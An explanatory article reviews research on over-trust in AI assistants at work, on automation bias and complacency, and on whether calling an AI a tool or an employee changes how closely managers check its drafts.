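# Over-trust in AI assistants at work: how seeing them as tools or as actors affects checking

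## What does it mean to trust an AI system the right amount?

Over-trust in an AI assistant means trusting it beyond what it can reliably do. At work, this leads people to accept drafts, figures and answers that they should have checked, and some of those are wrong. Engineers and psychologists encountered the same problem decades ago with autopilots and automated factories, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from their work.

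Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to draft her department's budget for next year. The columns add up and the commentary reads well, but the draft still includes a software licence that the department cancelled in March. She reads it through, finds nothing odd and signs it without opening the list of current contracts, which would have exposed the mistake.

One possible explanation is that she sees the assistant as a tool, like a calculator, whose work people don't supervise. If she had seen it as an actor, like a new colleague who produces his own work, she might have checked the figures. But she may also have been in a hurry, the last twenty drafts may have been fine, or checking may have seemed like more trouble than it was worth. People call all of these "trusting the AI", so the phrase is a poor guide to which explanation is true.

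### Trust, reliance and checking

Much of the research uses a definition from *Trust in automation* (2004), by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. The agent can be a machine or another person.

Trust, defined this way, is an attitude the manager holds, while reliance is her behaviour, in this case whether she uses the draft. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

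People also rely on systems they say they distrust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgements about as much on the advice of either. In an older experiment with simulated flights, which the psychologist Linda Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, students underestimated an aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. They still followed nearly four of its six wrong instructions on average, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted the aid.

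Scepticism about AI in a staff survey is weak evidence that staff check its output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right answers. Questionnaires about people's general attitude to automation may be no better. In one condition of a 1993 experiment cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures and low scorers caught 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect.

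Checking, or verification, is separate from either. It means comparing an output with evidence independent of the system before acting on it. The manager only read her budget, so by that standard she did not check it. Careful reading can expose a sentence that makes no sense, but not a plausible figure that is out of date. To check the budget, she could have compared it with the contracts list. Asking the assistant whether it is sure doesn't count as checking, because the answer comes from the same source as the mistake.

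Trust is not in itself a failing. Lee and See note that it replaces supervision where direct observation is impractical, between people as much as with machines. A manager who rebuilt every budget line from the invoices would avoid the assistant's errors but gain nothing from using it.

### Too much, too little and about right

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the task at hand. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust.

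Parasuraman and Riley (1997) provide the matching terms for behaviour in their classification of the ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when people stop monitoring it or let its output bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of too many false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues say that both failures are frequent.

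Parasuraman and Riley also describe a category called abuse, which concerns designers and managers more than users. It means automating a function without due regard for how this affects the people around it, so that their jobs become whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. An employer who installs a drafting assistant and adds "review the output" to somebody's duties, with no extra time for it, comes close to this.

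Calibrating trust is hard because one level of trust rarely fits a whole system. Suppose the budget assistant gets 99% of its sums right but only 70% of its guesses about next year's prices. A manager who trusts everything it produces "about 90%" trusts the sums too little and the price guesses too much. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes one function of a system from another, and "temporal specificity" for trust that follows changes in what the system can do over time or between situations. If a user formed an opinion of an assistant in January and hasn't revisited it since the supplier replaced the underlying model, their trust has little temporal specificity. Lee and See also use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes levels of ability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system's ability barely changes the user's trust. Everett and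 colleagues make a similar point about surveys, where the useful question is "Trust which AI to do what?"

Even with perfectly calibrated trust, how much to check also depends on the stakes. Suppose the manager knows that each line has a 2% chance of being wrong, and so trusts them all equally. An error in the stationery line hardly matters, so that line needs little checking. An error in the salary line might cost €50,000, which makes the expected loss €1,000, so it is worth spending an hour with the payroll records if that would find the error.

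Two older terms for misuse recur in the research on AI. One is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including evidence that contradicts it. Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center, studied it in flight simulations and divided the mistakes into two kinds. A commission error means acting on the machine's wrong advice, as the manager did when she signed for the dead licence. An omission error means failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when an assistant that normally flags overspending doesn't flag one overspent line and the manager misses it.

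Complacency means monitoring a system less closely than its error rate warrants, usually after a run of good performance. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that operators in process plants would not monitor equipment effectively once it had run acceptably for a long time. A classic remedy was to make the operator keep a log, but Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

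Researchers disagree on how distinct automation bias and complacency are. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats them as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the terms interchangeably. The distinction seems worth keeping for office work, because someone who never looked at the contracts list has a different problem from someone who looked, saw the conflict and went with the assistant anyway.

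### How to measure over-reliance

Researchers usually measure reliance by giving people a series of AI answers, some of them wrong, and recording which ones they accept. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers accepted, and under-reliance is the share of right answers rejected. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and a user responds like this:

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
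|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right | 87 (appropriate reliance) | 3 (under-reliance) | 90 |
| Assistant is wrong | 8 (over-reliance) | 2 (appropriate rejection) | 10 |

Under-reliance is 3 out of 90, or about 3%, and over-reliance is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Yet the user made the right call 89 times out of 100 (87 good acceptances and 2 good rejections), and a manager who saw only that figure would probably be satisfied.

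The 89% looks worse next to other users of the same assistant:

| User | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Right calls (of 100) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 87 | 8 | 89 | 80% | 3% |
| Accepts everything unread | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100% | 0% |
| Sceptical, checks a lot | 81 | 2 | 89 | 20% | 10% |

The user who reads nothing gets the best score. The sceptic lets through a quarter as many errors as the original user but only ties with her, because rejecting a right answer lowers the score as much as accepting a wrong one. In most workplaces these mistakes aren't equally serious. Rejecting a good budget line means a few minutes of rework, while accepting a bad one may cause the department problems all year.

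Accuracy is nevertheless the most common measure. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which has the same defect. Our first user agrees 95% of the time, but that figure alone doesn't distinguish agreement with good advice from agreement with bad advice. Skitka's simulated flights show the problem in real data. Students with the aid handled about 89 of 100 events correctly, compared with about 84 without it, so a supervisor looking at totals would have seen only an improvement.

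The over-reliance rate is also hard to measure precisely, because it is based only on wrong answers and a good assistant produces few of them. If a user accepts eight out of ten wrong answers, the usual 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from roughly 44% to 97%. With an assistant that is right 99% of the time, an employer would need about a thousand answers to collect ten errors, and someone would have to identify them.

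When a user accepts a wrong answer from an AI, the AI may not have misled them, because they may have already believed the same thing. Many experiments therefore have people answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their minds. Researchers can then look only at the cases where the person and the AI disagreed. Raees and Papangelis use "relative self-reliance" for how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong, and "relative AI reliance" for how often people who started out wrong switched when the AI was right. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this two-step design. It gives a cleaner measurement but is quite different from ordinary office work, where a manager hasn't prepared her own budget before she sees the AI's draft. Twenty of the 22 also tested novices, mostly on tasks where they had little to lose, so the rates they found may not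 apply to an accountant who has to sign off on the figures.

The accept/reject table also doesn't record checking. A user who verified 87 right answers before accepting them gets the same entries as one who accepted them without checking. To tell these users apart, a researcher has to record whether they opened the source document and for how long.

### What "seen as a tool" can mean

The claim that people check AI too little because they see it as a tool could be about what the system is called, how it behaves, or what users believe about its mind. People can easily mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about another.

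The label is what an organisation calls the system. Tool framing presents the AI as an instrument that its user operates and is responsible for, while actor framing presents it as having a role, such as teammate or employee, and producing its own work. Labels can matter because, as Everett and colleagues point out, people who meet a familiar word in an unfamiliar use tend to carry over features of its main meaning. It is less obvious what they carry over from "employee", since managers review employees' work but also hand tasks to employees so as not to think about those tasks.

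Behaviour is what the system does in the course of the work. Some assistants only produce text when asked, while AI agents also take actions, such as sending email or changing files. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a set of tests for such agents, covers much of what one would expect of a colleague, including verifying figures against authoritative records, keeping accurate logs, giving bad news plainly and bringing problems to the person who decides. The authority an organisation gives the system also matters. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in healthcare, finance and management, distinguishes who issues a decision from who must answer for it, and finds AI systems in the roles of assistant, arbiter and manager. A system is a manager in this sense, regardless of job titles, when its output has become the default instruction around which people organise their work. A simple scheduling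 program could fill that role without conversing with anyone.

Belief is what the user thinks about the system's inner workings, including whether it understands the request, means well, or has any intentions at all. People apply social rules and expectations to computers, whether or not a machine is a proper object of trust. Everett and colleagues cite a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but odd to say "I trust the moon". Attitudes also vary between groups. Romeo and Conti cite research in which European Americans tended to want control over AI and to view it as a tool, while Chinese participants were more open to AI having autonomy and to feeling connected with it.

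The label, the behaviour and the belief can vary separately. A company may announce a "digital employee" that its staff regard as autocomplete. Someone else may feel sure that a product sold as a productivity tool understands her.

The same AI agent can be labelled a tool or an actor. For example, an agent might pull figures from the ledger, draft the budget and email it to the finance department. One firm could list it in the software inventory as a budgeting tool, while another puts it on the organisation chart as a junior analyst. The program is identical in both firms and makes the same mistakes at the same rate. An experiment that changes only the label can therefore test whether the label alone affects how closely people check the agent's work. It cannot show what would happen if the agent behaved differently, or if its users came to believe that it had a mind.

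## Why would people check a tool less than they check a colleague?

People rarely check calculators, partly because calculators are good at arithmetic. According to the tool explanation, people also check them less because they see them as tools, and will check an AI assistant just as little if they see it the same way. Several theories support this explanation, but others imply that people are less critical of a colleague than of a machine.

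### Trust as a habit of not asking

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes the most direct argument in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, which describes a form of trust that people can have in objects. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. A novice climber who hangs from a rope and keeps telling herself that it will hold is relying on the rope but doesn't yet trust it, while an experienced climber thinks only about the climb. Nguyen describes a training method in which beginners jump off the wall repeatedly, from slightly higher each time, until falling bores them. They already knew that modern ropes don't break in normal use, but practice lets them stop thinking about the rope.

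By Nguyen's definition, a person who trusts a source is inclined to accept what it delivers straight away and to deflect questions about whether to do so. Evidence can still make them doubt the source, but it has to be stronger than would ordinarily be needed. Suppose the manager from the budget example notices that software costs look a little high. She might check the contracts list if she were neutral about the assistant, but with an unquestioning attitude she lets it pass.

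This differs from Lee and See's definition of trust as an expectation of help, because a person can doubt a source in general and still not question it in a particular case. Nguyen gives the example of a researcher who studies how memory fails and accepts that her own does too, but never doubts her memory of when her doctor's appointment is. Likewise, an employee can agree that AI systems make things up and still accept a draft from one without reading it. That would help explain why people follow systems they say they distrust.

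Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because they can't question everything they depend on. In his view, its purpose is to integrate outside things into a person's own agency, so that they work almost like memory or hands. He goes where his phone's calendar alerts direct him, and takes the absence of an alert as proof that he has nowhere to be. He and his wife share an online shopping list, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it without asking who added what. This lack of questioning also lets mistakes through. If the calendar drops an appointment, he misses it, which is what the previous section called an omission error. A supplier can also change a product people rely on in this way without their noticing, and an organisation's routines for software can spread one person's habit to everyone.

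But Nguyen's account covers people as well as objects. His examples include a doctor, a spouse and other drivers. After another driver hit him head-on, his opinion of the average driver's goodwill stayed the same and he relied on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer drive without suspicion. So the account doesn't by itself predict that people will check a tool less than a colleague they have worked with for ten years.

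Nguyen's account does suggest which things people integrate most easily. Farmers depend on the weather but rarely speak of it betraying them, and Nguyen guesses that the weather is too obviously independent for anyone to treat it as part of themselves. The ground is easier to integrate because it is mute and simple, and a smartphone because it seems designed to conform to its owner's will. An assistant that waits for a request and does what its user asked should therefore become part of her routine more easily than one that chooses its own tasks and raises objections. Because this prediction is about how the assistant behaves, labeling it a tool or a colleague might make little difference.

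### Can anyone trust a machine at all?

Many philosophers reject the idea that people can trust objects. *Trust in Technological Systems* (Nickel, 2011) quotes the philosopher Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996, "Trusting is not an attitude that we can adopt toward machinery." She thought her old car could be reliable, but that only things with wills could be trustworthy. At that time Jones held that trusting someone involves optimism about their goodwill and an expectation that the thought of being counted on will move them, and a car has no goodwill.

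Jones followed Annette Baier, who distinguished trust from reliance by how people react when each fails. Suppose a lecturer notices that a neighbour walks past her door at five to twelve every day, and uses this as her signal to leave for class. If he stays at home one day, she may be disappointed but has no complaint against him, whereas she would feel betrayed if he had promised to knock.

Jones's account of what trust is suggests a reason to check colleagues *less* than tools, though she made no claim about how often people check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* explains that trusting someone means accepting that they have some discretion, and that beyond a certain point, the more one monitors a person, the less one trusts them. People sometimes refrain from monitoring others out of respect. A manager who reworks a colleague's figures may therefore signal that she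 doesn't trust him, but she can rework a program's figures without offending anyone. If people only rely on machines and never trust them, the decision to check one depends on whether the benefit is worth the time and effort.

Nickel thinks that people who rely on a machine feel entitled to expect it to work, as well as predicting that it will. He describes spending a day on a manuscript, pressing "save" and feeling entitled to find the latest version there in the morning. If it is gone, he is angry at the computer, whereas a gambler who bet on heads has no such grievance against a coin that lands on tails. According to Nickel, the difference is that the word processor is *supposed* to save the file, because that is what it is for. Since nobody could justify their reliance on every device they use, he argues that people are entitled by default to rely on technology until they have a specific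 reason for doubt.

A default like this would discourage checking, but it fits some uses of an AI assistant better than others. Saving a file is a well-defined task, and the user will notice by the next morning if it failed. Predicting next year's prices is much less well defined, and it is much less clear how the user would recognise a failure.

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, shows that the two camps classify the same behaviour differently. The people of Königsberg supposedly set their day by the philosopher Immanuel Kant's punctual walks. On accounts like Jones's, they relied on Kant without trusting him, but on Nguyen's, they trusted him once they stopped thinking about it. Viehoff argues that a community could manage with either concept if everyone knew which one they were using, but that reserving trust for persons makes it harder to say that we distrust a machine. *(E)-Trust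 and Its Function*, by contrast, draws on Jones's later work to argue against applying trust to human–AI relations. A study of checking can leave much of this dispute open, because people can stop monitoring a machine whether or not philosophers call that trust.

### Checks designed for liars

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, propose that humans have mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation from others. They compare these to how people walk down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also track each other's paths, mostly without being aware of it, and pay more attention when somebody looks aggressive or absent-minded. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, and its opposite is blind trust.

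In this theory, vigilance mainly guards against deception. Sperber and colleagues reason that other people are mistaken about as often as we are and know things we don't, so relying on their competence, even blindly, should usually benefit us. The bigger danger is that their interests differ from ours, which gives them reasons to mislead us. Sperber (2013) later defended the theory in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, arguing that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of this vigilance.

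If this is right, a salesman who recommends fifty extra software licences should arouse suspicion because he earns a commission. The manager's budget assistant earns nothing, so the same recommendation from it might go unchecked, even if it were wrong more often than the salesman. This extends a theory about communication between people to AI, and people could still be vigilant about the assistant's competence. An AI assistant also differs from a tool like a climbing rope because it talks. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) cites research that users attribute motives and intentions to chatbots, which may make them more vigilant, but also that fluent and authoritative answers can make them less so.

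The theory also suggests a reason for poor checking that has nothing to do with tools. Vigilance takes effort, and Sperber and colleagues expect people to put little effort into checking information that doesn't matter to them. They discuss an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, in which participants read invented facts such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Distracted participants tended to remember false statements as true, which Gilbert took as evidence that people accept first and examine later. But learning that a Monishna is not a star has few consequences. When other researchers used statements whose falsity did have consequences, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. An employee who only forwards the budget may therefore read it less critically than the manager who must work within it, even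 if both see the assistant in the same way.

The media researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed a more specific mechanism, the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that a machine's work is accurate, objective and free of ulterior motives. Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested a version of it in 2019 with 160 people who were booking flights. Participants were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one, and those who already held this assumption about machines were the most willing to give theirs to the machine. However, disclosing a card number is quite different from accepting a budget.

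Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas found a similar preference among 55 Colombian students, who chose a guide for each of 30 situations from an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest. Adults were the most popular choice at 35%, followed by AI at 28%, and AI was the main choice for factual questions. Students with less trust in people were more likely to choose AI, as one would expect if AI appeals to people because it has no agenda. But the students chose between descriptions and never received an answer to check.

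### The expectation that machines are nearly perfect

Older experiments directly measured what people expect of machines. In a series at Cameron University in Oklahoma, which Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students viewed about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. About half of the photographs showed one. Before the students began, the researchers told half of them that a computer program that searched for contrasts would help them, and told the others that they would see a previous participant's answers. Both groups learned that their aid was imperfect.

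| | Errors expected in 200 photographs | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 14 | 93% |
| Previous participant | 46 | 77% |

The students had not yet seen either aid perform, so the difference came entirely from their beliefs about machines and people. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues then compared reliance on automated and human aids in three experiments with nearly 275 students. Researchers now use the term "perfect automation schema" for the belief that automation performs almost perfectly.

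Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann found in 2007 that whether people trust an automated adviser more than a human one can depend on the adviser's expertise. They gave participants written descriptions of human and automated advisers, some novices and some experts. Participants expected the automated advisers to be more reliable at both levels. However, they trusted the automated novice more than the human novice, but the human expert more than the automated expert. *Who's the real expert here?* later used similar descriptions in a simulated military task, where participants chose a convoy route through an area with roadside bombs. It reports that participants tended to trust the human adviser more, though with an exception. People may expect a machine to be better at spotting things and still prefer an experienced person's judgement about where to drive.

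High expectations don't always lead people to use a machine's answers, either. In one of the soldier experiments, students saw the program's answer before giving their own. They made errors on 27% of the photographs that the program got wrong and 13% of those it got right, so misuse was more common than disuse. In other experiments, students saw the program's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own answers or the program's. Even among those who had learned that the program had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own.

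Office work usually resembles the first arrangement, because the manager sees the assistant's draft before she has formed her own view. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the misuse in that arrangement to automation bias, but would expect ready-made answers from human aids to have the same effect. This is a problem for the tool explanation, because the manager would then be tempted to skip the contracts list when a colleague gave her a finished draft, too.

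### Why a visible mistake can cost a machine more

Because people expect a machine to make fewer errors, they can lose more trust in it when it makes as many as a human. At the rates the Cameron students predicted, the program would make between one and two errors in the first 20 photographs, and the previous participant between four and five. If each made four, the human would have done slightly better than expected, while the machine would have made nearly three times as many errors as expected. Someone who revises their opinion in proportion to the surprise would lose faith in the machine but not in the human, although both performed equally well.

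Madhavan and Wiegmann had participants screen luggage with help from advisers that were right either 90% or 70% of the time. At 70%, the advisers' mistakes led people to use an "expert" machine's advice less than that of an equally unreliable human expert.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the wider pattern algorithm aversion in 2015. In several of their experiments, participants used application data to predict how well business students had performed. Some first saw a statistical model's predictions for similar cases and how far off they were. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's predictions or a human's. Seeing the model's predictions and errors made people less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

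Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. In one of their experiments, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and could revise their guess. Everyone received the same number as advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an algorithm and others it came from other people. Participants moved about 45% of the way towards the number when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

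These results conflict less than you would expect from their names. Logg and colleagues' participants never found out whether the algorithm had been wrong, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants watched it make mistakes. The tasks also differed, since adjusting an estimate towards advice is a smaller step than handing over the whole forecast. Still, both results are consistent with people starting with a high opinion of machines and lowering it sharply when they see an error.

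People may lose less trust in a machine that gives bad advice if it resembles a person. In 2016 Ewart de Visser and colleagues had people solve a task with advice from a computer, a human-like avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually worse. Trust held up better with the more human-like advisers. When the researchers added human-like attempts to repair trust, the differences between advisers largely disappeared. This resilience can be a disadvantage for checking, because users should start to question advice that is getting worse.

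But people don't always react sharply to machine errors. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. One part failed periodically. Participants could switch each part between manual and automatic control, but they rarely changed their initial choice within a session, even after a failure. This fits better with Nguyen's view that trust has inertia, so people don't distrust the pavement because of one uneven paving stone.

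Checking less can sustain the high expectations that led to it, because people can react only to errors they find. If the manager discovers the cancelled licence in her budget, she may go through every line of the next draft or give up on the assistant. But she won't know about the mistake if she never opens the contracts list, and she will then have even less reason to open it next time.

### Why people might check a tool more

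The strongest reason to expect people to check a tool more closely is that they have to answer for the result. Someone who sends a wrong invoice can't blame the calculator. If the manager regards the budget as her own work, produced with software, its mistakes are hers, but she may feel less to blame if she regards it as a digital colleague's work.

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to others. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that only some forms make people think more carefully. Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy and how people reached their decisions, and have a legitimate reason for asking.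 People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who learn only afterwards that they are accountable tend to defend what they have already done. Calling the assistant a tool won't create these conditions if nobody will ask the manager how she arrived at her figures.

Skitka, Mosier and their colleague Mark Burdick applied the idea to automation in 2000. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than those who were not. This shows that responsibility can improve checking, but not that calling a system a tool makes people feel responsible.

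The Cameron University studies hint that people regard a machine's contribution as closer to their own. The researchers asked students why they had staked their coupons on their own answers. Of those with a human aid, 44% gave a moral reason, for example that it was fairer to earn rewards by their own performance, compared with 17% of those with an automated aid. One reading is that profiting from another person's answers feels more like taking credit for somebody else's work than profiting from a program's answers does. Ownership gives the manager a reason to check the draft. But if Nguyen is right that people question least the things they have made part of themselves, such as their own memory, ownership may also make her less likely to think of checking.

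People can also work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call "social loafing". In a 1982 experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues cite, people listed uses for a knife either alone or in groups of nine, and those in groups produced fewer ideas each. The difference disappeared when the object was a detached door knob, which is harder to find uses for. The usual explanation is that people try less hard when they think the group can do without them. An AI "teammate" might have this effect on a reviewer, and so might a tool if its user thinks it is better at the job than she is.

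The final objection comes from research known as "computers are social actors". Starting in the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people apply social rules to ordinary computers even though they know these are machines. In one experiment, participants rated a computer's performance more kindly when they entered the rating on that computer than when they entered it on a different one, as though they were being polite.

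In 1996 Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon tested whether a computer could be a teammate. They had 56 people work with one and told some of them that their results depended on the computer's performance as well as their own. These participants thought its information was better and conformed to it more than the others did. Giving the person and the computer a shared team identity did not have this effect. If this carries over to AI assistants, people could accept more of a "digital colleague's" output when their own success depends on it, while the name alone might make no difference.

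The politeness effect may not carry over to AI assistants. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment with desktop computers in 2023 and did not find the effect. People may have stopped responding socially to a familiar machine, or they may now need stronger cues to do so. An assistant that chats, remembers its user's name and apologises gives far more of these cues than a 1990s desktop did.

### Predictions that an experiment could test

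Suppose two groups of managers review the same budget, which contains errors. One group reads that an AI tool produced it, and the other reads that an AI employee did. The machine heuristic and the expectation of near-perfection predict less checking under the tool label, if "employee" makes the managers think of a person despite the word "AI". Accountability theory predicts more checking under the tool label, if that label makes the managers feel responsible. Nguyen's account predicts little difference if both groups are new to the assistant, because neither has had time to integrate it. The next section describes an experiment of this kind.

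The average result alone cannot show which account is true, because two of these effects could cancel out. A researcher would also need to record whom the managers blame and what they do after finding an error. The table lists what each account implies, though several come from writers who never wrote about checking.

| Account | Checking | Blame for an error | Reaction to a visible error |
|---|---|---|---|
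| Unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | Least for whatever is part of the routine, whether tool or person | A sense of betrayal, as with one's own memory | Small lapses change little, but a shock can end the trust |
| Machines get only reliance (Jones) | Depends on the track record and the stakes; colleagues may get less out of respect | People, never the machine | Disappointment and a lower estimate of reliability |
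| Vigilance and the machine heuristic (Sperber, Sundar) | Less for sources that seem to have no motives | A fault, with no suspicion of intent | More doubt about competence, little about honesty |
| Expected near-perfection (Dzindolet) | Little until the first visible error | The machine | A sharper loss of trust than for a human |
| Accountability (Lerner and Tetlock) | More for a tool, if its user expects to explain the result | The user | Closer checking of the next output |
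| Social responses (Nass) | Less for an AI presented as a teammate | Shared with the AI | More forgiveness for a human-like system |

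## Does calling an AI a tool or an employee change how carefully people check it?

In January 2026, Emma Wiles of Boston University and three researchers from the consultancy BCG ran a very similar experiment, reported in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu et al., 2026). They had 813 managers look for errors in documents that supposedly came from an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. On average, managers did equally well whichever author the researchers named. But the minority whose firms already list AI agents on their organisational charts did worse when they thought the author was an AI employee than when they thought it was an AI tool. This is the reverse of what the tool explanation predicts.

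### How common are AI employees?

Wiles got the idea at a conference in October 2025, where two human resources executives recommended treating AI agents like real employees to raise productivity, according to *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times).

Wiles and colleagues use "AI employee" to mean an agent with a standing role in the organisation, which might include a set of tasks, access to data and some authority to act. Their hypothetical example, Heath Ledger, handles incoming invoices for a finance department. It matches each invoice to a purchase order, drafts a memo recommending whether to pay, and schedules routine payments, but a human manager must approve any payment before it is sent. It also has a job title and monthly performance reviews.

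Before the experiment, the team surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources (HR) and finance. Of these, 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts, and 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate. These figures probably overstate how common the practice is among all employers. The managers came from a commercial network of experts, about 85% of them worked in the United States, and 40% used generative AI for work every day. A 2025 McKinsey survey that Wiles and colleagues cite found that only 23% of organisations had adopted AI agents at all. The question about charts also covered workflow charts, and showing which step of a process an agent handles is a smaller commitment than listing it among the staff.

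Firms that put AI agents on their organisation chart may still call AI a tool. Among managers at those firms, 51% said their organisation presented AI as a teammate and 76% said it presented AI as a tool, so at least a quarter reported both. Some firms also change their minds. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ‘employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, recalls that the software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage "digital employees", then withdrew part of the plan after a backlash.

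### Five documents in twenty minutes

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment, and the researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check. Finance managers reviewed budget documents and HR managers reviewed job descriptions. Everyone had 20 minutes to get through as many as possible of five documents, marking anything that looked wrong. The documents and the errors in them were the same for all three groups, but the introductions differed:

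| | AI tool (261 managers) | AI employee (274) | Human employee (278) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | None | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Who drafted the documents | The manager, using the tool | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| How long the manager had worked with it or him | "Recently started using" it | Six months | Six months |
| Place in the organisation | None given | Direct report, on the department's chart | Direct report, on the department's chart |

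State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026), an article on a marketing site, describes two of the errors. A budget document claimed that a contract would reduce costs, but the attached spreadsheet showed them going up. An advertisement for an entry-level job asked for more than ten years of experience. A manager could catch either error by reading closely and comparing parts of the material. If the other errors were similar, the experiment tested careful reading more than checking against evidence from outside the draft. It would not have shown whether the manager in our budget example opens the contracts list.

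### Scoring a review

Counting the errors each manager found would be a poor measure, because a manager could find all of them by marking every line. Wiles and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines two rates. Recall is the share of the errors that the manager caught, which is the same as the catch rate. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that pointed to real errors. F1 is their harmonic mean:

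F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 11 passages, of which 8 are real errors. Her recall is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and her precision is 8 out of 11, or 73%. Her F1 score is 2 × 0.73 × 0.40 ÷ 1.13, or about 0.52. A colleague who flags 100 passages and catches all 20 errors has a recall of 100% but a precision of 20%. An ordinary average would rank the colleague higher, at 60% against 56%. But F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates, which stays close to the lower one, so his score is 0.33.

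Wiles and colleagues treated the F1 score as missing if a manager flagged nothing, so it leaves out anyone who would approve a draft unread, which matters for a study of over-trust. The accuracy results cover 713 managers and exclude another 100 who never submitted their reviews. The label had no clear effect on how many failed to submit, so their absence probably didn't create the results below, but it may hide some of the worst reviewing.

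### The average effect was close to zero

Managers in the tool group had an average F1 score of 0.481. The "AI employee" label lowered it by 0.003 and the "human employee" label by 0.001. The 95% confidence interval for the "AI employee" effect runs from about −0.04 to +0.03, so the experiment could have detected a moderate average effect, but it found none.

The comparison between the tool and the human matters most for the tool explanation, which in its simplest form predicts that people check a program's work less closely than a colleague's. These managers were just as accurate with either, but all three groups missed most of the errors. With 20 minutes for up to five documents, the tool group caught 41%, and the other two groups caught about the same share.

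Some managers may not have noticed the label. When asked afterwards who had drafted the documents, 76% of the tool group answered correctly, compared with 89% of the AI employee group and 74% of the human employee group. Missing the label would make any real effect look smaller, but it would hardly make a large one disappear.

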